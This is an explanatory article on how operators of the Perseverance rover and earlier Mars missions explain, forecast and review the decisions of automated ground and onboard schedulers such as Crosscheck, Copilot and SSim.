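Bresina and colleagues suggested showing operators several plans that differed in important ways, so that they could compare the trade-offs. Operators also wanted to restrict what the planner could change, for example by protecting the morning's activities while it looked for room in the afternoon. Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank later developed ways to calculate how far a limit would have to move in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, with answers such as "if the deadline was 1 hour later, it would work".

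### Did later missions adopt these ideas?

Better explanation remained a goal for the tools that followed MAPGEN. Bresina and colleagues thought it would have greatly helped with operator training as well as daily planning. Bresina and Morris report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (2007) that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of the ground system planned for Curiosity. In their 2006 paper, they had raised the possibility of adding their explanations and recommendations to that system and collecting feedback from mission engineers.

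The tool for the Phoenix lander avoided much of the problem by giving the planner less information. According to Aghevli and colleagues, the version of EUROPA used for Phoenix had no model of the spacecraft and represented only the activities' names, their start and end times, and the timing constraints between them. It therefore lacked the expansions and exclusion rules that had made MAPGEN's nogoods so long, and its conflicts would have looked more like those in the Constraint Editor. Separate software checked other aspects of the plan. The web page *Ensemble planning tool used by Phoenix science team* reports that the team used the tool in operations after the landing in May 2008.

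This approach was less suitable for Curiosity, whose more complex instruments meant the mission needed more automated help. The developers intended its planner to check and repair violations of flight rules, so it again needed a model of the rover. Barreiro, Boyce and colleagues (2012), in *EUROPA*, report that EUROPA's general-purpose display software could by then show the violations affecting an activity when the user moved the mouse over it. They list Curiosity's science operations among the software's uses. Neither they nor Aghevli and colleagues mention compressed nogoods or the two-part explanations, so it is unclear whether any mission ever used them.

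## How does Crosscheck explain why an activity was left out of Perseverance's schedule?

For each activity missing from a schedule, Crosscheck shows when in the scheduling run the activity stopped fitting and which constraints clashed then. This usually takes a line or two, whereas MAPGEN's nogoods could contain dozens of constraints. The explanations are shorter largely because Perseverance's scheduler uses a simpler method and never revisits an activity it has placed.

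Planners on the ground enter the sol's activities and constraints in a web application called COCPIT. It warns them immediately if the timing constraints they enter contradict each other (Deliz, Connell and colleagues, *COCPIT*). COCPIT then sends the plan to Copilot, the ground scheduler, which returns a start time for every activity it can place. COCPIT marks the rest as failed and gives the planner a link to Crosscheck (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020, *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*).

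### How the scheduler places an activity

Copilot and the onboard planner use the same algorithm, which *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) describes in prototype form. The algorithm goes through the activities in order of priority. For each one, it finds the start times that break no constraint and normally picks the earliest.

To find those times, the scheduler keeps a timeline of each state or resource's predicted value over the whole sol. One timeline shows when the arm is in use, for example, and another shows the battery's charge. Each activity the scheduler places changes the timelines. To test a new activity, the scheduler adds it temporarily and checks whether any value breaks a limit. It only needs to check the points where a timeline changes.

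The scheduler handles each activity in two phases. In the first, it considers seven kinds of constraint: the activity's time window, its dependencies on other activities, the equipment it occupies, the rover states it needs, the rover states it changes, the data it produces, and whether it may run during a communication pass. For each kind, the scheduler calculates valid intervals, the stretches of time in which the activity would satisfy that constraint for its whole duration. It then intersects these intervals, keeping only the times that are valid for every constraint.

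In an invented example, the planners allow a 30-minute arm measurement to run between 09:00 and 13:00, and it must follow an image that ends at 09:20. The scheduler has already placed a drive from 11:00 to 12:00, and the rover can't use its arm while driving.

| Constraint | Start times it allows |
|---|---|
| Time window | 09:00 to 12:30 |
| Dependency on the image | 09:20 onwards |
| No arm use during the drive | Up to 10:30, or from 12:00 |
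| All three together | 09:20 to 10:30, or 12:00 to 12:30 |

The second phase deals with energy, peak power, heating and sleep. The scheduler treats an activity and its preheats as one block. The block's length depends on the time of day because the mechanisms take longer to warm up when Mars is colder. If the arm needs an hour's heating in the morning and its heaters can't start before 08:45, the measurement can't start before 09:45. If the battery and peak power allow it, the scheduler puts the measurement at 09:45, even though nobody entered that time as a limit.

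### Why the order matters

This method can leave out an activity that would have fitted if the activities had been scheduled in a different order, as in the case of the panorama and the dust-devil film. Rabideau and Benowitz acknowledge this weakness.

The developers accepted such losses and deliberately kept the requirements loose. The scheduler does not have to find the best schedule, place as many activities as possible, or even place every mandatory activity. The main reason was the rover's computer, which runs at 133 MHz and shares its time among about 90 flight software tasks, according to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines 2025). Backtracking to rearrange activities already placed would have made runs much longer. Agrawal and colleagues cautiously estimated 60 seconds for a run without backtracking. In its first year of regular use, the onboard planner averaged six seconds per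 run.

Copilot runs on much faster computers on Earth and could search more thoroughly, but the team gave it the onboard planner's algorithm so that working with Copilot would prepare people for the onboard planner.

Because the scheduler doesn't backtrack, the activities' priorities strongly affect the schedule. Software on the ground sets them, starting from rules of thumb and then using a "squeaky wheel" method, which reruns the scheduler and moves activities that had trouble up the order. Dependencies also affect the order. If an image must follow a drive, the scheduler has to place the drive first, however much the scientists want the image. An activity's place in the order is therefore not a reliable measure of its scientific value. A scientist who hears that a "higher-priority" activity took the slot could easily think that activity was judged more valuable.

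### Finding the step where an activity first fails

The scheduler tries to place each activity at its own step in the run. When it can't place one, Crosscheck moves that activity up the order and reruns the scheduler on a shorter plan to see whether the activity would have fitted at an earlier step. The earliest step at which it would have failed is called its first failure step.

In an invented plan, activity 16 is sixteenth in the order and is left out of the schedule. It fits alongside activities 1 to 10, but not once activity 11 is added. Crosscheck finds this out with a binary search instead of trying each step in turn. The search tries a step near the middle of the range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer.

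| Run | Step tried for activity 16 | Activities placed before it | Result | Possible first failure steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 to 7 | Fits | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 to 11 | Fails | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 to 9 | Fits | 11 or 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 to 10 | Fits | 12 |

The first failure step is 12, immediately after the scheduler places activity 11, which Yelamanchili and colleagues describe as directly conflicting with the missing activity. The number of runs grows slowly with plan size, so a plan of 250 activities needs about eight runs.

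From this result, the planner knows where to make a change. Adjusting activities 12 to 15 won't help, because activity 16 would have failed before the scheduler reached them. The planner can change activity 11's constraints, change an earlier activity so that activity 11 is scheduled elsewhere in the plan, or change activity 16's constraints. Sometimes an activity fails even with nothing else in the plan, in which case there is no conflicting activity to move.

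One repair may not be enough. If the planner moves activity 11, activity 13 may still block activity 16. Crosscheck shows this only after the planner runs the scheduler again.

### Could adding an activity make room?

The binary search assumes that once an activity stops fitting, adding more activities can't make it fit again. Without that assumption, Crosscheck could not discard half of the remaining steps after each run.

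The assumption is safe for many constraints. The scheduler gives activities 1 to 7 the same times whether or not activities 8 to 15 come after them. Activities 8 to 15 occupy equipment and use data volume, so adding them can only reduce what is left for activity 16.

Crosscheck's search assumes that an activity that doesn't fit in a partial plan won't fit in a longer one either. Without special handling, dependencies would break this assumption. If activity 16 must follow activity 9, it can't fit in a plan containing only activities 1 to 7, but it may fit once activity 9 is there. If the first run tried that shorter plan, the search would then wrongly discard all the longer ones. Crosscheck avoids this by ignoring a dependency until the partial plan includes the activity it refers to.

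State requirements need a stricter rule because more than one activity may satisfy them. For example, activity 16 might need the drill stowed, which either activity 4 or activity 9 would do. If the scheduler can't place activity 4, the requirement seems impossible to meet in a plan of seven activities, although activity 9 could still meet it. Crosscheck therefore ignores the requirement until the plan includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

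Heating may be an exception that neither rule covers. Chien points out that activities using the same heated part of the rover can share a preheat, so one activity could make another easier to place. For example, activity 16 might use the arm and have to start between 15:30 and 15:40. It needs a 20-minute preheat, but the arm's heaters can't begin a preheat after 15:00, so the scheduler can't place activity 16 on its own. Activity 9 also uses the arm, until 15:25, and its preheat began much earlier. If the scheduler can keep the arm warm for a few more minutes after activity 9, activity 16 doesn't need a separate preheat and fits. If activity 11 then takes the arm at 15:30, activity 16 can't be placed again.

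In this case the first run, with activities 1 to 7, fails, so the search looks only at shorter plans. It finishes at step 1 and identifies the heaters as the cause. That explanation would be correct for an otherwise empty sol, but in the actual plan the arm is already warm and the conflict is with activity 11, so the planner might spend time on the wrong problem.

Agrawal and colleagues describe special treatment only for dependencies and state requirements, not for heating. Whether heating misleads the search in practice depends on how the scheduler merges preheats. Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the onboard planner.

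### Finding the constraints that clash

Once Crosscheck identifies the first failure step, it looks for the constraints that failed there. If the activity ran out of valid intervals in the first phase, Crosscheck looks for the smallest sets of constraints that together rule out every interval.

Suppose a 40-minute activity may run between 10:00 and 12:00 and must follow another activity that ends at 11:30. Each constraint alone leaves enough time, since the time window is two hours long and the rest of the sol after 11:30 is free. Together they leave the 30 minutes from 11:30 to 12:00, which is ten minutes too short. Crosscheck compares each overlap with the activity's duration, so it counts this one as empty and reports the time window and the dependency as a failing pair.

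The planner can then let the activity finish at 12:10, shorten it to 30 minutes, or get the earlier activity to end by 11:20. Crosscheck shows the two constraints, but the planner chooses which change to make.

The search starts with single constraints. If any of the seven kinds has no valid interval of its own, Crosscheck reports it and stops. Otherwise it intersects every pair, then every group of three, and so on until it finds at least one group with no room. It reports all the failing groups of that size. (The pseudocode that Agrawal and colleagues print has the stopping test the wrong way round, but their text and the account by Yelamanchili and colleagues agree on this procedure.)

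Three constraints can clash even when every pair is compatible. Take a 30-minute activity that:

- may run between 10:00 and 12:00
- must follow another activity that ends at 10:15
- needs the arm, which is free from 10:00 to 10:30 and again from 12:00

No start time satisfies all three constraints (the window, the dependency and the arm), although any two of them can be met. The window and the arm allow a start at 10:00, the dependency and the arm allow a start from 12:00, and the window and the dependency allow a start any time from 10:15 to 11:30.

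This can happen only because the arm is free in two separate stretches. If each constraint allowed a single unbroken range of start times, checking constraints singly and in pairs would be enough, because if every two ranges overlap, all of them share at least one start time. It is therefore unsurprising that the largest failing set Agrawal and colleagues found in realistic plans had only three constraints.

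Crosscheck first combines all the constraints of each kind, then searches through sets of these combined constraints. With *n* kinds there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and Crosscheck recalculates the intersections for each set from the beginning, which can take up to *n* operations. The worst-case work therefore grows as O(*n*2ⁿ), so each extra kind more than doubles it. With seven kinds there are only 127 non-empty sets to check, and 63 of them contain three kinds or fewer.

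Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, had already described a faster algorithm, which divides the constraints into two halves. If the constraints in the first half conflict on their own, the algorithm discards the second half. Otherwise it finds which constraints in the second half are needed for the conflict, then which in the first, splitting each half again in the same way. When the conflict is small, this takes far fewer checks than trying every combination. The algorithm also lets users rank constraints, so that the explanation favours the ones they consider important.

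Agrawal and colleagues mention QUICKXPLAIN as a possible improvement, but say that this calculation does not noticeably slow Crosscheck. Switching would also have a drawback, because a single run of QUICKXPLAIN finds one minimal conflict, whereas Crosscheck's search finds every failing set of the smallest size.

Because Crosscheck stops at the smallest size of failing group it finds, it can miss larger ones. If an activity has a failing pair and a separate failing group of three, Crosscheck reports only the pair. The planner discovers the group of three only after fixing the pair and rerunning the scheduler, much as users of MAPGEN's Constraint Editor found conflicts one at a time.

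Crosscheck's explanations are shorter than MAPGEN's partly because Perseverance's scheduler keeps the times of activities fixed once it has placed them. When it considers a new activity, it only checks whether that activity fits into the remaining gaps. Fixing the times makes failures easier to explain, but it also causes some of them.

### When energy, power or heating is the problem

An activity can have valid intervals left after the first phase and still fail in the second. Crosscheck can then report several reasons:

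- the battery's charge would fall below its minimum
- the rover would draw too much power at once
- a period of sleep or waking would be too short
- a preheat would fall outside the hours when its heater can operate, or outside the plan

The scheduler may try several start times, and each can fail for a different reason. Crosscheck lists every distinct reason. For example, an early start might need too much energy for heating, while a later one would exceed the power limit because the rover is warming up for a drive.

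A planner may not have to resolve every reason on this list, because each may apply to a different start time and the activity needs only one that works. Making the early start feasible would be enough, even if the later start still drew too much power. In the first phase, by contrast, the planner has to resolve every failing pair of constraints, although one change may resolve more than one pair.

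### What the planner sees

Crosscheck displays the schedule as it stood at each step of the scheduler's run. Three timelines show the activities the scheduler has placed, those it has not reached yet and those that have failed. Two more show energy use and peak power. Clicking on an activity shows the schedule at the step where the scheduler tried to place it, with the valid intervals for each constraint and their intersection. For a failed activity, a note gives the first failure step and the reason.

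Yelamanchili and colleagues work through a case in which an activity's time window clashes with the rule about what may run during communication passes. The first failure step is 2, and the only activity ahead of it is a communication pass. Moving the pass, relaxing the rule or changing the window could each solve the problem in principle. Science planners can't do the first two, so they would change the window.

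In another case, an activity has a dependency that requires it to run at the same time as a second activity, but both need the same equipment. Crosscheck reports two failing pairs, the dependency with the time window and the dependency with the equipment. Yelamanchili and colleagues expect a planner to change or remove the dependency. Agrawal and colleagues, discussing a failure with the same combination of constraints, think the planner probably can't remove the dependency and suggest moving the activity it refers to. Moving it would not help if the two activities really must run together, because they would need the same equipment whenever they ran, so the planner still needs to know what the dependency is for.

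State requirements can call for a different kind of repair. For example, if an activity needs the drill stowed and nothing earlier in the plan stows it, the planner may have to add an activity to stow it.

When an activity is left out for lack of energy, the user can click on any time in the plan and see every activity up to that point, ranked by how much energy it has used. In a sample plan that Agrawal and colleagues show, the three largest users of energy by 08:50 are all preheats: about 232 watt-hours for the driving mechanisms, 162 for the arm and 19 for the mast. To reduce the energy spent on preheating, the user would have to remove the activities that need the heat or move them to a warmer part of the sol.

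A similar list for peak power includes only what is running at the chosen moment.

### What Crosscheck leaves unexplained

The list of energy users can include activities that didn't contribute to the shortage. Suppose the rover takes an overnight reading that uses 100 watt-hours, then sleeps until its battery is full at 07:00. An image planned for 14:00 is left out of the schedule because there is too little energy. The overnight reading may be at the top of the list, but removing it wouldn't help, because the battery would have been full at 07:00 anyway. Agrawal and colleagues planned to fix this by restricting the list to activities that affected the charge at the chosen time.

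The first failure step can also mislead when energy is short. A long drive and its heating might use nearly all the available energy, and a two-minute weather reading might then use the small amount that the omitted image needed. Crosscheck would identify the weather reading as the conflicting activity because the image still fit until the scheduler added the reading. A planner who also checks the ranked list will see that the drive used far more energy.

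Crosscheck does not look for a different order that would fit every activity into the schedule. For the panorama and the film, it could report the clash but not the order that would have avoided it.

Crosscheck also does not work out how to get the activity into the schedule. Agrawal and colleagues say that it gives guidance on relaxing constraints, but this guidance only names the constraints involved. They left explicit suggestions, such as how far to extend a window, for future work. The planner also has to rerun Copilot to find out whether a change has pushed another activity out of the schedule.

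Crosscheck gives less explanation for activities that were scheduled. The valid intervals show which times were open, and a planner who knows that the scheduler favors early starts can usually work out why an activity was placed where it was. But the only written explanations are the failure notes, which cover only the activities that were left out.

### What Crosscheck added to the Rosetta display

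Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet orbiter, had used a similar scheduler. Chien, Rabideau and colleagues call it ASPEN-RSSC because they adapted it from an existing planner, ASPEN (*Activity-based Scheduling of Science Campaigns for the Rosetta Orbiter*, 2015). According to a JPL project page, it took science campaigns (groups of related observations) in order of priority and calculated valid intervals for each observation.

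Crosscheck automates two tasks that Rosetta's operators had to do themselves. Those operators could see a fixed picture of each scheduling step and the valid intervals, but they had to compare the intervals by eye to find which constraints clashed. They also had to work out how early in the run an observation would have failed.

Perseverance's operators needed explanations more than Rosetta's did. Agrawal and colleagues explain that Rosetta's campaigns competed for the same resources but did not depend on each other, so operators could trace a scheduling failure to the campaign that had used the scarce resource. On Perseverance, an activity may also be left out because an earlier one ran too late or did not leave the drill in the right position.

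### Crosscheck's role today

Crosscheck was part of daily operations almost from the start of the mission. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes planners using it with Copilot by March 2021, a month after the landing.

Copilot had less to decide at first. Deliz and colleagues explain that planners pinned each block of activities to an exact time, and Copilot checked whether those times were possible and added the necessary heating and waking periods. If a pinned time broke a rule, Copilot left the activity out, and the planner needed to know which rule. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that the team was using Crosscheck both for activities that people had scheduled by hand and for the ground scheduler's decisions.

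Planners have since moved towards giving activities a range of times, which gives the scheduler more freedom, so the order in which it schedules activities matters more. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes Crosscheck as the tool that shows the steps of the ground schedule and explains failures, ideally so that the team can deal with them before uplink. Hazelrig and colleagues also listed it among the mission's planning software in March 2025. The onboard planner was still in regular use in December 2025, according to an abstract by Chien for an October 2026 conference.

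The ground software now also adds constraints. Connell and colleagues describe automatic rules that keep incompatible activities out of communication passes. In the early months of onboard planning, the software also added dependencies to every plan to keep activities in order. A failure note could therefore refer to a dependency that no human planner had entered. MAPGEN's operators had similar trouble with ordering decisions they could not see, although Crosscheck at least identifies the kind of constraint.

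Crosscheck can help the team fix a failure before uplink only if the failure appears in the ground schedule. Copilot builds that schedule from predicted durations. If a drive on Mars takes longer than predicted, the onboard planner may have to drop an activity that Copilot had scheduled.

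## How can operators foresee what an onboard planner will do?

Before uplink, Perseverance's operators simulate the sol they consider most likely, using software that closely matches the rover's own. They also write restrictions into the plan so that the real sol is unlikely to differ much from the simulated one. JPL once considered simulating many possible versions of each sol and dealing with the bad ones in advance, but by 2025 the mission had decided it could generally manage without this.

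### From a timetable to a plan file

Until October 2023, Perseverance followed a master sequence, a list of commands with fixed times. Every earlier Mars rover had worked the same way, according to Parjan and Gaines, in *In OBP We Trust*. The onboard planner works instead from a plan file, which lists activities and the conditions for running them. Connell and colleagues show three activities in both forms:

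| Activity | Master sequence | Plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science | Starts at 11:54:30, cleanup at 13:05:38 | Time range 11:30 to 13:30; expected duration 53 minutes; needs the mast and camera heated |
| Drive | Starts at 13:12:34, cleanup at 15:10:21 | Must start after remote science; needs the driving mechanisms heated; can't overlap a relay pass |
| Imaging after the drive | Starts at 15:19:50, cleanup at 15:53:54 | Must start after the drive; can't overlap remote science |

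The master sequence also sets when the rover's computer wakes up (11:42:03) and shuts down (15:59:12). The plan file omits these times because the planner works them out on Mars, along with the heating.

One onboard activity can bundle several activities that operators entered separately, so the ground software must combine their time windows. At first it kept only the times that suited every activity in the bundle. Hazelrig and colleagues report that this felt too strict and that the teams accepted a looser calculation that should work 99% of the time.

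To predict what happens when something goes wrong, operators need to know exactly how a dependency between activities is worded. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, the second of four activities ran so long that the third could no longer start in time. If the fourth activity required the third to have finished, the planner dropped the fourth as well. If the condition was "finished or not scheduled", the fourth still ran.

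Some of the rules would surprise most people. If the flight software can't find an activity in the current plan or the last two, it treats any condition about that activity as false. "Activity X has not been scheduled" therefore counts as false when there is no activity X.

### What makes the schedule change

The rover's onboard planner can take tens of seconds to generate a schedule. A second onboard program, the plan controller, checks about once a second whether it is time to start or stop an activity.

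Gaines explains that the controller can make small changes without waiting for a new schedule. If the rover is idle, it can start a later activity early. If an activity isn't ready, for example because the arm is colder than predicted and needs more heating, the controller can delay it. If the delay gets too long, the controller vetoes the activity and leaves the planner to reschedule it.

Chien lists the events that make the planner produce a new schedule:

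- a new plan takes effect
- the rover wakes up
- the controller vetoes an activity, or an activity fails or stops before it is complete
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount
- a timer runs out (the planner revises the schedule hourly while the rover is awake)

Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, according to Chien's conference abstract. Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) had anticipated about 15 revisions a day in *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*.

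Operators can send the planner up to 100 activities, but it considers only a limited number at a time, starting with the highest-priority ones and adding others as places become free. In one test with 20 activities and a limit of ten, the first schedule contained only ten, and the next added five more. The planner may therefore not yet have considered an activity that is missing from the rover's morning schedule.

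### Why one forecast is not enough

A change of a few minutes can alter which activities run. In an invented example, a sol includes a drive that starts at 12:00 and should take an hour. The two activities after it both need the camera mast. The panorama takes 40 minutes and can start at any time up to 15:00. The film of dust devils has lower priority, takes 30 minutes and must start between 13:00 and 13:45. Neither can run during a relay pass from 13:45 to 14:00. Heating is not a problem in this example, and the planner reschedules as soon as the drive ends, giving the panorama the earliest start it can.

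| Drive ends | Panorama | Film |
|---|---|---|
| By 12:35 | Straight after the drive | Runs after the panorama |
| After 12:35, up to 13:05 | Straight after the drive | Dropped |
| After 13:05, up to 13:15 | At 14:00, after the pass | Runs straight after the drive |
| After 13:15 | At 14:00, after the pass | Dropped |

In a forecast based on the predicted drive, the planner drops the film. But if the drive runs ten minutes late, the panorama no longer fits before the pass, and the planner runs the film instead. Simulating one very short drive and one very long one would not reveal this either. The film would run after the short drive and be dropped after the long one, so an operator might reasonably assume there was a single cutoff between them, when there are three.

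On a real sol, the schedule also depends on temperatures, available energy and whether each activity succeeds. If each of 16 revisions had only two possible outcomes, there would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible paths through the sol. Many would differ only trivially, but nobody could check them all by hand.

### Copilot and SSim

Copilot uses the same algorithm as the onboard planner, so its schedule gives operators a first forecast of how the planner would arrange the activities if everything went as predicted. Operators use a simulator called SSim to see how the schedule might change during the sol.

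JPL built SSim from modules of the real flight software. According to Connell and colleagues, it starts from data the rover has sent back about its condition, checks the plan file and generates a schedule. It then simulates the rover carrying out that schedule and rescheduling along the way. The output has the same form as data from the rover, so operators can view both in the SP Dashboard and follow the schedule as it changes through the day.

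Even with the same software, the simulation can differ from the flight because its inputs differ. Connell and colleagues list three differences:

- **Rescheduling triggers.** An activity that ends early or late can trigger rescheduling. Activities don't last as long in the simulation as they do on Mars, or last longer, so the planner may reschedule at different points.
- **Battery charge.** The rover estimates its charge as the sol goes on, while the simulation relies on a prediction.
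- **Temperature.** The rover measures how warm its mechanisms are. The simulation has only predictions, so it can get the length of a preheat wrong.

Some of these errors consistently go in one direction. Waldram says that the conservative ground model shows the battery falling lower than it really does. Operators take advantage of this by marking extra activities as optional, because the ground power model doesn't count optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues note that these tend to run even when the model shows too little energy for them. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully. An operator could therefore have been right 96% of the time, without any simulation, by predicting that every optional activity would run.

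Other errors are harder for operators to allow for. In March 2025, the mission was still using three unreconciled power models. The onboard planner also relies on heating workarounds that reduce its margins and that users can't see. As a result, Hazelrig and colleagues say, the rover sometimes seems to break the laws of physics.

SSim still helps the team catch bad plans before uplink. Waldram reports that the team caught far more of the problems linked to Simple Planner on the ground, some of them with SSim, than on the rover. But this doesn't show how often SSim's start times are right.

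JPL also used simulation to check the routes of the two December 2025 drives for which Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints. Engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before uplink, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). People also reviewed the routes and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, made a minor change where ground-level images that the model had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly.

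### Simulating the same sol many times

Monte Carlo simulation deals with uncertain durations by simulating the sol repeatedly, with different durations each time. Before Perseverance landed, Chi and colleagues added it to the "squeaky wheel" method of setting priorities. Their program ran ten simulations of the plan before each adjustment. The resulting plans lost fewer activities than plans whose priorities came from a human expert's schedule.

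For each run, the program drew every activity's duration from a normal distribution. The average was 90% of the planned duration, and the standard deviation was set so that 10% of activities ran longer than planned. An activity planned for 60 minutes would therefore take 54 minutes on average. The 6-minute difference has to equal about 1.28 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 6 ÷ 1.28, or about 4.7 minutes.

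Ten runs may be enough to guide a search for better priorities, but they are too few to estimate risk. If an activity has a 5% chance of dropping out of any one run, there is about a 60% chance that it won't drop out of any of the ten.

Operators would need more simulation runs and a good way to view them. Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues argue in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization* (2019) that people need an intuition for how an automated system makes decisions before they will adopt and trust it. JPL developed a display to show operators the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues still described the display and the repeated simulations as prototypes.

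#### What a 30% risk means

Suppose operators simulate a sol 1,000 times, and the planner drops an image in 300 of the runs. If the simulation represents the sol correctly, the image has about a 30% chance of being dropped. Random variation between runs makes this estimate uncertain by only about three percentage points either way.

The simulation's assumptions matter much more. Suppose the sol includes a one-hour drive, and the planner drops the image whenever the drive takes longer than 56.5 minutes. With Chi and colleagues' distribution, that happens in about 30% of runs. If the drive instead finished 28% early on average, as Curiosity's activities did, and the spread stayed the same, it would happen in about 0.2% of runs. Another 100,000 runs would not reveal that the assumed average was wrong.

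Chi and colleagues also assumed that activities run late independently of each other. If a drive and some arm work each have a 10% chance of running late, both will be late in about 1% of the simulated runs. On Mars, a cold morning might delay both, so the real figure could be as high as 10%. The simulation would then greatly underestimate the risk of losing an image that can still be taken after one delay but not after two.

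Operators also can't tell from the 30% why the image drops out. Comparing the 300 runs without the image to the 700 with it would reveal the 56.5-minute cutoff, but not whether a long drive uses too much energy or pushes the image past its time window. The repair depends on the cause, since a wider window won't help if the battery is the problem. To find the cause, operators need to examine the schedule in one of the failed runs, much as Crosscheck does for the ground schedule.

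#### Checking the forecast against real sols

Operators can't judge a 30% forecast from one sol, because the planner either runs the imaging activity or drops it. They would have to compare many such forecasts with what happened. Out of 100 activities with a 30% risk of being dropped, the planner should drop about 30, and anything from 21 to 39 would be unsurprising. If it dropped only ten, the simulation would be too pessimistic.

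To test the forecasts, operators would need to record each one before uplink, for the exact plan they sent. If they saw a 30% risk that the planner would drop an image and gave that image a wider window, the old forecast would no longer apply. They should also check that the planner drops activities with a high forecast risk more often than those with a low one. If the planner drops 30% of all activities, a program that gives every activity a 30% risk will look accurate but won't help operators work out which ones to worry about.

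Checking predictions of dropped activities could take a long time if the planner rarely drops any. Chi and colleagues cite a rate of one dropped activity every 90 sols for Curiosity, which would give only about seven in 656 sols. Predicted start times would be quicker to check because every activity that runs has an actual start time to compare. JPL staff's 2025 talks about Simple Planner don't report either kind of check.

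#### Why the mission settled for the most likely sol

Hazelrig and colleagues call the original idea simulating "the multiverse". The mission now simulates the most likely version of the sol and responds to problems that actually occur. They say this is generally enough to predict the day, even if some activities switch order, because the way people use the rover leaves fairly few possibilities. Most cameras work in daylight, many activities can't overlap, and scientists set time windows. The team also avoids plans that let the rover choose between very different sols, so operators won't expect a drive and find that the rover drilled instead.

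This seems a sensible choice for a team with only a few hours to plan each sol, but it hides some risks. In the invented example, the image runs in 70% of the simulations, so the most likely sol includes it and operators get no warning that it might not run. The flight software's fault protection would keep the rover safe, but it wouldn't save the image. Losing the image may not matter much if the rover can photograph the rock the next day, but it matters more if the rover is about to drive away.

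### Making the planner easier to predict

The mission also made forecasting easier by limiting what the planner could do. In its first release, SP1, the planner could start activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order, which Waldram compares to an accordion. The ground software's automatic constraints reduced overlaps and limited how far activities could shift. Connell and colleagues say this took extra work but was worth it, because it built trust and let the team test the software in stages.

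If operators require the film to come before the panorama, both activities run whenever the drive ends by 13:15. Operators then have one cutoff to remember instead of three, and the film is dropped in fewer cases. But the fixed order can make the rover finish later when the drive ends early. If the drive ends at 12:20, a planner that is free to choose the order can schedule the panorama immediately, then the film, and the rover finishes by 13:30. With the film first, the rover has to wait until 13:00 to start the film and until after the relay pass to take the panorama, so it finishes at 14:40, 70 minutes later.

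A limit on how far activities can shift makes their start times more predictable, but it can also cause the planner to drop activities. If filming must start by 13:10, a drive that ends at 13:12 rules it out, even though there is still time to finish filming before the pass.

SP1 still saved a good deal of energy, but Parjan and Gaines report that 20% of the savings went to waste because the rover's battery had reached its charge limit. Waldram says SP1 constrained plans too much, and lifting its restrictions became the team's top strategic priority for Simple Planner after deployment.

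The second release, SP2, allowed the planner to reorder activities within the operators' constraints, start drives earlier, extend them and add optional activities. Operators can give a drive more time than the ground power model would support, and the rover's commands can stop the drive if the battery runs too low. The rover can often go further as a result, but operators know less about where it will end up.

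It is hard to say how much of the gain came from lifting the restrictions. Gaines credits the onboard planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year, including up to 75 metres in a single drive, but that year covered both releases. Under SP1, one drive had already gone 70 metres further than predicted and freed a sol for other work. The case for SP1's predictability is decent, but it rests on the structure of its plans rather than on measurement, and there is no published comparison of how well operators predicted the planner under SP1 and SP2.

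Even under SP2, the planner has less freedom than its software allows, because the mission has never switched on some features, such as letting the planner choose between different versions of an activity. Waldram explains that these features were not useful enough to justify testing and supporting them, so any gain in predictability is a side effect.

Operators can also use energy to make an activity more likely to run as planned. Chien describes a rule for activities that need heating and have less than 15 minutes of flexibility in their start time. For these, COCPIT automatically adds a helper activity 20 minutes earlier, which forces the rover to wake up and heat its mechanisms sooner.

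Suppose an image must start between 09:00 and 09:10 and needs a 40-minute preheat, which would normally begin at 08:20. If the heating takes 15 minutes longer than predicted, the camera isn't ready until 09:15 and the planner drops the image. With a helper activity at 08:40, the preheat begins at 08:00, so even with the same delay the camera is ready at 08:55, in time for the image. The drawback is that the rover must wake earlier, when it may be colder, and keep the camera warm until the image starts.

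## How do operators find out afterwards why an onboard planner changed the schedule?

Perseverance's operators use downlinked data to rebuild each schedule the onboard planner made during the sol, which shows them what ran and when. To work out why, they also need the constraints, temperatures and battery charge that the planner used, and sometimes have to rerun its code. A spacecraft in the outer solar system could not send back that much data, so JPL researchers have proposed estimating what is missing. Operators would then know only the planner's probable reasons.

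### When a surprising schedule is correct

Castano and colleagues point out that a surprising sol is not necessarily a sign of trouble when the planner is onboard. In the earlier example of the panorama and the film, the drive ended ten minutes late. An operator comparing that sol with the forecast would have found that one activity ran when it was not supposed to and another ran an hour late, even though the planner had obeyed every constraint.

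*Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes how onboard planning changes the operators' checks. They ask whether the spacecraft's behaviour was "in family", or similar to what a healthy spacecraft could have done with the same plan, instead of whether it was "nominal".

A planner can also mask a developing fault by rescheduling around it. Suppose the heater on a rover's arm is slowly failing, and over a few months the time it needs to warm the arm rises from 40 minutes to 60. With a fixed timetable that allows 50 minutes, the arm work would fail on the first sol that heating took longer, and somebody would investigate. An onboard planner delays the arm work until the arm is warm and moves later activities to make room. Everything still runs, so operators may not notice the heater problem until a cold morning pushes the arm work past its time window.

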